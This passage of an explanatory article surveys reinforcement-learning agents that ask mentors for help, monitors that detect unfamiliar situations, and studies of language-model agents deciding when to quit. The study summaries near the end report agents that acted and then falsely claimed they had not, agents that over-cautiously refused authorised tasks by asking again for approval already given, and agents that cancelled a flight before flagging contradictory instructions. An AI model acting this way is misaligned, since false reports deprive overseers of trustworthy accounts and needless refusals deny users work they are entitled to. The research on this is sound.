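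Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget, though single runs can exceed it. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's error margins are valid, and that the designer knows limits on how sharply the environment can change from one state to the next. They report that their method was safer and performed better than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware.

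### The two doors with a teacher

In the two-door example, the agent knows what staying earns and, in Abbeel and Ng's setting, the rewards in each room, but it doesn't know where an untried door leads. Their algorithm doesn't specify what the model should assume about state-action pairs without data, so the outcome depends on the designer's choice. If the model assigns probability p to an untried door leading to the good room, opening it appears to be worth 9p.

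| Teacher's demonstrations | Model's guess for an untried door | What the agent tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the left door | p below 1 | Left door | Stops with 9 |
| Opens the left door | p = 1 | Either door, since they look equal | Stops with 9, perhaps after falling into the trap |
| Only stays | p below 5/9 | Staying | Stops with 5 |
| Only stays | p above 5/9 | Either door | Stops with 9, perhaps after falling into the trap |

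If the teacher opens the left door, the designer can remove the danger by breaking ties in favour of what the teacher did. If the teacher only stays, an agent that guesses p = 0.5 matches the teacher at once and stops, so it never learns that 9 was available. This counts as success under the theorem. The outcomes that include the trap also assume that someone returns the agent to the start after each run, because otherwise it could not recover from opening the wrong door.

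The mixed agent fares worse with the good teacher. If its learner outputs "I don't know" for both doors, the agent expects a return of 10. The teacher's policy is worth 9, so the teacher provides no trace, and the agent opens a door at random. If the learner wrongly predicted that the doors stay shut, the agent would report 5, and the teacher would show it the left door.

SOOPER would avoid the trap with either teacher. Suppose each step behind the right door costs 1, the budget is 0.5 and the cautious policy is to stay. The pessimistic cost of an untried door is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which exceeds the budget, so the agent stays and earns 5. If the cautious policy instead comes from a teacher who opens the left door, the agent can follow it and earn 9.

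## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A mentor is available while the agent acts, and can help with situations that a teacher giving demonstrations in advance couldn't foresee. When the agent's learner returns "I don't know", the agent can ask the mentor what to do instead of trying the action, as R-max would, or avoiding it, as MOReL would.

If the learner predicts which action the mentor would take, the KWIK bound limits the number of questions, because every answer gives the learner the observation it was missing. If the mentor's choice were an exact linear function of ten known features, the agent would need at most ten questions in total. A learner that instead predicts where actions lead gets less from each answer. If the mentor opens the left door, the agent sees what is behind it but still has no data on the right door.

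### KWIK learning in proposals for AI alignment

Researchers who study how to make AI systems act as people intend took up KWIK learning around 2016. In the wiki article *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) argued that the usual learning guarantees are too weak when new situations differ from the training data and a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. In jessicat's example, a system predicts how a person would answer a question by consulting 100 predictors, one of which is good. This is essentially the noisy union algorithm, with a person supplying the answer whenever the predictors that have done well so far disagree. However, according to jessicat, KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones.

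*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas for keeping increasingly capable systems in line with their operators' interests. A talk on the same agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), discusses KWIK learning under the heading of inductive ambiguity identification. An inductive ambiguity arises when the training data fit several rules equally well. Suppose every training photograph of a tank shows a cloudy sky and every other photograph shows a clear one. The data then can't separate "tank" from "clouds", and a system that detects this would ask about a tank under a clear sky.

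If a mentor has time for only a few questions, the system has to choose them well. Paul Christiano posed this as an open problem in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions a day, a person has time to answer one of them, and a day goes badly if any of the system's answers is unacceptable. If a bad hypothesis differs from the right one on a single question each day, random checks would take 100,000 days on average (about 274 years) to find such a question, but a check aimed at the disagreement would find it on the first day.

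*Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the bad hypothesis is adversarial and deviates only in a few strategically chosen situations. The mentor's answer in one of those situations would eliminate it, but the system has to find the situation first. It can do so by comparing answers when it has a short list of separate predictors, as in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, but a single large predictor has no such list to compare.

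### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

KWIK doesn't allow any wrong predictions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows mistakes but limits the total harm they can do. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor to choose the action. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

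An agent whose payoff, its chance of avoiding catastrophe, is 0.999 on every step has only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, even though its average payoff is high. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, the mentor's chance of getting through the run minus the agent's, to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in reality one observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

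The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor would choose for a different input, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, this adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

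Even with this assumption, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of its steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows.

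Suppose the agent has a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action adds 1/40,000 to the risk on average, so the agent's chance of getting through is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through.

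The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive about 88 per cent of the time. If the agent asks on a fixed share of its steps, no number of sections in that range makes the proof work.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The result changes if the policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than c metres" has VC dimension 1, because no value of c makes the agent brake for the farther of two cars but not the nearer.

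The inputs must also be spread out, so that no small set of them is much more likely than its size suggests. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension instead, which is the smallest mistake bound any learner can achieve for it. The algorithm for two actions then works as follows:

1. Keep a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. With a small probability at each step, ask the mentor as a check and lower the weights of the policies that disagree.
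2. Pick a policy, favouring those with high weights, and see which action it recommends.
3. If the mentor has chosen that action for a sufficiently similar input before, take it.
4. Otherwise ask, take the mentor's action and remember the answer.

The checks limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and step 3 limits the harm each time it does. The table shows how the bounds change with the length of the run when each input is a single number. It assumes L = 1 and leaves out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class.

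| Steps | Largest distance that counts as similar | Wrong actions | Total added risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.3% |

The longer run has a lower total risk because the designer sets a stricter standard of similarity from the start. Running an agent for a billion steps doesn't make it safer if it was set up for a million.

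Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies when catastrophe is impossible, it can also learn that class when catastrophe is possible, as long as it can ask for help. An ordinary learner that makes few mistakes is enough for this once each mistake does little harm, so the agent doesn't need a KWIK learner.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 model covers only safety, and an agent that stayed behind in the two-door example would count as perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no second attempt, while asking less and less often. In 2025 they showed that it can, if high reward means nearly as much as the mentor would earn. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then follows their own path. If the agent falls into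 a trap, the reward it misses at every later step therefore counts against it, which is not the case under sample complexity.

The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. One example is a run of a million steps in which a single number between 0 and 1 describes the state, L = 1, and the learner would make at most 20 mistakes if it saw the mentor's action after every step.

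- From constant feedback to occasional feedback. The agent asks on a random tenth of its steps and lets the learner see only those. The bound on expected mistakes grows tenfold, to 200.
- From occasional feedback to avoiding catastrophe. The agent also asks whenever the mentor hasn't chosen the proposed action within a distance of 0.0001. The total added risk is at most 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. This takes on the order of 10,000 further questions for each action.
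- From avoiding catastrophe to high reward. The algorithm stays the same. "Risk" can stand for any change in where the agent ends up, so at every step the agent's distribution over states is within 0.02 of the mentor's. With rewards up to 1, the agent loses at most about 20,000 out of a possible million.

The third reduction resembles the simulation lemma's argument about drift, but here the differences over the whole run add up to only 0.02.

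Local generalization now also has to hold for transitions, so taking the action the mentor would take in a similar state must lead to nearly the same next states as taking the mentor's action for the current state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, describing spots by size alone would break the assumption, and the description would have to place these two far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody yet knows how to build.

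The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of features. Leaving out constants, the agent asks a question on at most a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of steps, for T steps and n features. For a million steps, that bound is 3 per cent with one feature, 53 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with a hundred. Lowering it to 10 per cent with ten features would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent currently learns only by asking.

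### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

Alongside their proof about curiosity, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds pessimism to this approach. Its agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of world-models, which can include models whose rules change over time. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. If three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent with β = 0.8 considers the first two and an agent with β = 0.95 considers all three.

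To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks for help when the modeled mentor's policy would be worth more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also asks for help when its worst-case value is zero, which means it has no plan it can rely on.

If the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models, the agent's policy eventually has at least as high a value as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. But an agent in a trap could still meet this guarantee, just as it could meet a sample-complexity bound.

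The protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened. For any such event E, the list of models includes one that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, because E has not happened yet. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time by itself is at most

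(1 − β) / (initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward).

If that model starts with a probability of 0.001, keeping the risk below 5 per cent requires a β of 0.99995. If a period under the mentor's control first raises the probability to 0.05, a β of 0.9975 is enough.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, but a program must be able to check for E within the computing limits that define the list of models. The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, however, so the agent is just as reluctant to cause a harmless or useful event for the first time. It can still outperform its mentor with familiar actions. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate, since computing its beliefs is infeasible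 except for very simple lists of models.

### Delegating to a mentor who is only sometimes right

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the MDP and the mentor's behaviour. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

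This is safe because Kosoy assumes the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. The mentor must also have at least a small probability of choosing an optimal action in every state. Each delegation gives the agent information about which hypothesis is right. The agent needs only a limited amount of information to identify the right one, so the number of delegations is limited, as in KWIK enumeration.

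The guarantee improves as the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret, as a share of the highest possible value, falls to a tenth of its size, while the bound on delegations grows only tenfold. Regret is relative to the best policy, not the mentor's. Suppose two safe actions give rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. A mentor who picks between them at random averages 0.65, but the average reward of Kosoy's agent approaches 0.8 as the horizon grows.

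| Agent | What it needs to know | What it assumes of the mentor | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A class containing the mentor's policy, and distances between states | A fixed policy whose actions carry over to similar states | Nearly the mentor's reward over the whole run |
| Cohen and Hutter | Lists containing the true world and the mentor's policy | Never causes the catastrophe in question | At least the mentor's value eventually, and probably no unprecedented events |
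| Kosoy | A finite list containing the true MDP and mentor | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Nearly the best possible reward over long horizons |

### The two doors with a mentor

In the two-door example, suppose the mentor knows that the left door leads to the good room and opens it when asked. If each question reduces the reward by c, asking at the start is worth 9 − c. Staying is worth 5, so asking is better when c is less than 4. If the agent has to ask again on entering the unfamiliar room, asking is better only when c is less than about 2.1.

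None of the three agents weighs this cost, and they behave differently at the start:

- Plaut and colleagues' agent asks as soon as its learner proposes a door, because the mentor has never chosen that action in a similar state.
- Cohen and Hutter's agent takes its time. Suppose it has no idea which door is good or which one the mentor would open, and that its random amount is evenly spread between 0 and 2 on a scale where the highest value is 1. Its worst-case value is 0.5, from staying. Half the time, it draws a mentor who opens the good door, worth 0.9, and it then asks with probability 0.2. It therefore asks on about one step in ten.
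- Kosoy's agent delegates at once, because under one of its hypotheses the mentor would never open the door it has in mind.

Kosoy's conditions also allow a mentor who opens the left door on only one step in twenty and otherwise stays. The agent then delegates twenty times on average. With γ = 0.9, delegating is worth more than staying only if the penalty for each delegation is less than 0.2.

### Mentors who err, answer late or cannot see the danger

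If the mentor in the two-door example picks the right door to open with probability q, and the wrong one otherwise, asking is worth 9q − c. Even when c is zero, asking beats staying only if q is above 5/9, the same threshold as for opening a door unaided. At q = 0.9, asking beats staying if c is below 3.1.

The theorems have different implications when the mentor is fallible. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the mentor, so if the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's target is also 37 per cent. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application without one. Kosoy's agent is more vulnerable to a mentor's rare mistakes. If the mentor takes an action that leads into a trap even once in 10,000 visits to a state, the agent may learn that the mentor sometimes takes this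 action, classify it as safe and then take it far more often than the mentor does. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, an event that the mentor has caused is no longer unprecedented, so the agent has no special reason to avoid it.

All three models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. In the two-door example, the agent can wait safely. If the answer takes k steps and the agent stays in the meantime, asking is worth 5 + 4 × 0.9^k − c, so the highest worthwhile cost falls from 4 to about 2.4 after five steps and 0.5 after twenty. A car heading for an obstacle cannot wait safely, so the designer has to give the agent a fallback action or make it ask earlier.

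A mentor may also fail to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who watches the agent and steps in when necessary might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a complicated failure, even if they would never stumble into that failure themselves. Asking the mentor to choose the action avoids part of this problem, because the mentor doesn't have to judge the agent's plan. But it doesn't help if the agent has already reached a state that the mentor would never have entered and doesn't understand.

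Plaut and colleagues suggest that, for tasks without a mentor, researchers study agents that learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) develops methods for environments with irreversible decisions. These methods require only the transition graph, which shows the states each action can lead to. If an agent knows the reward in each room, this graph would contain the one fact the agent needed from the mentor.

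## Getting trained agents to stop or hand over control

A neural network returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and no theorem establishes which situations it has learned to handle. The agent's designer therefore has to choose a signal that rises in unfamiliar situations, a threshold above which the agent stops acting on its own, and a fallback. MOReL could send unfamiliar cases to HALT because it was only planning, but an agent acting in a real environment needs a fallback that is safe and that it can carry out.

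### An agent that ran past the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested such signals in CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In the test, the coin can be anywhere, and the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended (*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024).

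Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels, for its next action. They first tried five signals based on the agent's action probabilities, such as the probability of its favourite action. They set the threshold at a percentile of the signal's values in training. With the 20th percentile, the agent would ask on 20 per cent of its steps in the training levels. It asked on nearly the same share in the test levels, so the signal hardly helped it detect the change in levels.

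Over 1,000 test levels, asking always beat acting alone, and the five action signals did about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a network that maps familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It did better than the action signals, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image, but it only matched an agent that asked equally often at random, which also clearly beat the action signals. They suspect that random requests help because many come early, before the agent has made a mistake.

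To see how much better a rule for asking could be, they trained two rules on the test levels themselves, which a designer usually can't do. Both far outperformed all the other methods. The rule that saw the raw image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. This is probably because running right always earned the reward in training, so the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no threshold on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

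### Which signals work

In a wider comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, and found no signal that works everywhere. The agent could hand control to an expert and take it back, but each step under the expert's control reduced the score. For example, if the expert earns 10 in 100 steps and the penalty for each step of help is half the expert's average reward per step, handing over 50 steps lowers the score by 2.5. They scored each method over a range of such penalties.

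No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and handing over at random was again among the strongest. Signals based on the agent's action scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in CoinRun.

Setting the threshold is difficult because the agent has mastered its training tasks and doesn't need help there. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a weaker agent on only a few tasks, used the original agent as the expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way ranked first in 14 environments. However, the designer must know roughly how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent.

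Choosing the threshold with full access to the test tasks brought little further improvement in most environments, but replacing the simple signals with a rule trained on the test tasks brought a large improvement in 10 of the 19 environments. The signal therefore usually limited performance more than the threshold did.

Robot monitors often combine several signals. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also uncertain. It predicted 91 per cent of failures. Raising an alarm when either sign appears catches failures sooner but interrupts more successful runs. Those extra interruptions may be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone.

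Measuring a robot's uncertainty about its actions is little help when the robot is consistently wrong. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a monitor that checked whether successive plans agreed caught only 12 per cent of such failures. A second monitor used a vision-language model to judge from images whether the task was progressing. Together, the two caught 88 per cent of failures, with 11 per cent false alarms.

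Results on real robots are still uncertain. The best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 14 failures on a task with cups, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, where the robot stopped before reaching any state that the monitor had learned to recognise. The estimated chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one was 70 per cent, with an interval from 49 to 90, so the monitor may have been no better than chance.

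### What an alarm is worth

An accurate alarm helps only if the fallback improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the state of simulated robots during a run, restoring it and trying different responses, 128,340 times in all. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, sometimes released its grip, and drew back. In other settings, the same script made recovery less likely.

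They also worked out when it pays to stop and start again. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, G the cost saved per caught failure and K the cost of a false alarm. In simplified form, acting on the alarms pays only if

false-alarm rate < p·d·G / ((1 − p)·K).

Suppose 10 per cent of runs fail, the monitor catches them all, each catch saves half the cost of a reset, and a false alarm costs 1.5 resets. The highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is then 0.05/1.35, or 3.7 per cent. In the simulations, the limit was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, even for a detector that caught every failure. The real monitors passed on standard detection measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the 15 comparisons by cost, acting on their alarms never had a lower cost than ignoring them.

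Every failure in these simulations was a run that exceeded its time limit, so failures wasted only time. If each caught failure in the example prevented damage equivalent to 7 resets, a false-alarm rate of up to 52 per cent would be acceptable. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm a failure does and how much of that harm the fallback can still prevent.

### When stopping is dangerous

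Stopping is often safe for a robot arm but not for a car in traffic. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway when smoke makes its camera images unfamiliar. If the agent just stops choosing actions, the car will keep moving with nothing steering it.

| Fallback | What happens | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 10 seconds and 150 metres | Traffic behind can stop too |
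| Hand over to a driver | If the driver needs 8 seconds, the car travels another 240 metres first | An alert driver, and an agent that can still drive until then |
| Pull over | The car slows down and moves to the hard shoulder | A clear shoulder that the car can still detect |

Plaut and colleagues mention a backup driver as one possible mentor, but their guarantees assume that the mentor answers in time. The car would still need a safe action while the driver takes over, such as slowing gradually. Pulling over is a prepared action, but it relies on the same cameras that caused the alarm. The designer should test pulling over in smoke, and preferably run it on a simpler controller with separate sensors.

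The car also has to check that a fallback is available before it needs one. If a tunnel has no hard shoulder, the car should ask the driver to take over before it enters.

### Language-model agents that may quit

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as email or banking software. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

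Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling it when it must quit, for instance if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Safety before → after | Helpfulness before → after | Tasks quit |
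|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Since every task had unclear instructions, the small loss of helpfulness doesn't show how often these agents would quit ordinary tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested agents on 120 hazardous cases and 24 matched cases in which the user had supplied the missing information or approval. It compared agents with no special instructions, with a cautious prompt, and with a program outside the model that checked each tool call. The program looked for missing details, tried to confirm the state of the system, and had a separate model judge whether the user had approved the action.

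| Model | Hazardous cases blocked: none / prompt / program | Authorised cases completed: none / prompt / program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 83.3% / 90.0% | 79.2% / 4.2% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 75.8% / 90.0% | 29.2% / 8.3% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 81.7% / 90.8% | 45.8% / 62.5% / 91.7% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised cases. It kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The program did much better, but the hazardous cases contained exactly the kinds of problem it was built to check for, so it may miss others.

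A simple threshold on uncertainty can also cause unnecessary interruptions. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that the signal that best detected failing runs also fired on successful ones, and wasn't the best for deciding when to intervene during a run. Its method estimates at each step how much intervening would help, and limits how often it disturbs successful runs.

### Whether language models know their limits

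Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train this ability directly. A model generates tasks meant to be feasible or infeasible for it, then judges the feasibility of each one eight times. Its reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. On a test of whether the model's later judgements matched its earlier ones, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6 to about 43 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B from 39.2 to 48.3 per cent. The reported 28 per cent gain for Llama is relative to its starting score.

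The reward measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that wrongly judged a task feasible all eight times would receive the full reward. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models' F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 6 to 7 points. Kale and Dhami compared the trained models only with their untrained versions, and both models are small.

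Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so that the agent should complete one and either decline the other or ask about it. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right, with 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Opus 4.7 with 59.4. On average, models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should decline or ask about.

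The agents often had the information they needed. Among failures where the problem became apparent during the task, 74 per cent happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. The agents were not significantly more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

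### Unpredictable outcomes and unclear goals

In the Bitcoin task, the agent can predict the outcome of either transfer almost perfectly. The money will arrive at the chosen address and won't come back. But the agent doesn't know which address the user wants, and more data on transfers wouldn't help.

A good transition model lets an agent predict what will happen, but not whether anyone wants it to happen. In CoinRun, an agent with a perfect transition model could predict where every jump lands and still not know whether the goal is to reach the coin or the right-hand wall, because both rules fit all the rewards from training. A KWIK learner that considered both rules and could see the coin would return "I don't know" about the reward once the coin was moved away from the wall, whereas the trained agent had in effect settled on one rule.

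*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another such agent, which had to visit several places in the right order and learned to follow a partner that did so. Its training included predicting the partner's relative position. The test paired it with partners that visited the places in the worst possible order. Even an accurate prediction of such a partner's position doesn't show whether the agent should follow it.

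| | The agent knows what is wanted | The agent doesn't know what is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| It can predict the outcome | Act | Ask the person |
| It can't predict the outcome | Test safely, gather data or avoid the action | Ask, and don't act until the outcome is clear too |

The robot system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can ask a person to clarify the task or retrain its low-level actions. Its design assumes that the robot's predictions are always right, yet the robot still needs to ask. Similarly, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's program makes three checks, and a better model could supply the facts for only one of them, the check on the state of the system. The other two concern missing details and approval, which have to come from the user.

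### Testing the agent

A test needs pairs of cases that differ as little as possible except that the agent should act in one and not in the other. The cases where it shouldn't act should include both unpredictable outcomes and unclear goals. For language models, Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* has 20 datasets covering unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information, although they test answers rather than actions.

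| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of unfamiliar or unclear cases caught before the agent acts | Overconfidence |
| Share of ordinary cases wrongly declined | Too much caution |
| Share of refusals that name the actual problem | Whether a person can fix it |
| Result compared with asking equally often at random | Whether the signal adds anything |
| Outcome when the fallback starts at the moment of the alarm | Whether the alarm comes in time |

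The first two measures have to be read alongside the share of cases that are unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the agent catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly declines 5 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. A mentor who sees this many false alarms may start approving requests without reading them.

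Small tests also give imprecise estimates. GPT-4o completed 22 of 24 authorised cases with the external program, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74 to 98 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent misses fewer than 1 per cent of unfamiliar cases, a designer needs about 300 independent cases without a miss. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of unfamiliarity that the designer thought to include. It's therefore worth keeping some kinds, such as a moved coin, entirely out of the data used to choose the signal and threshold.
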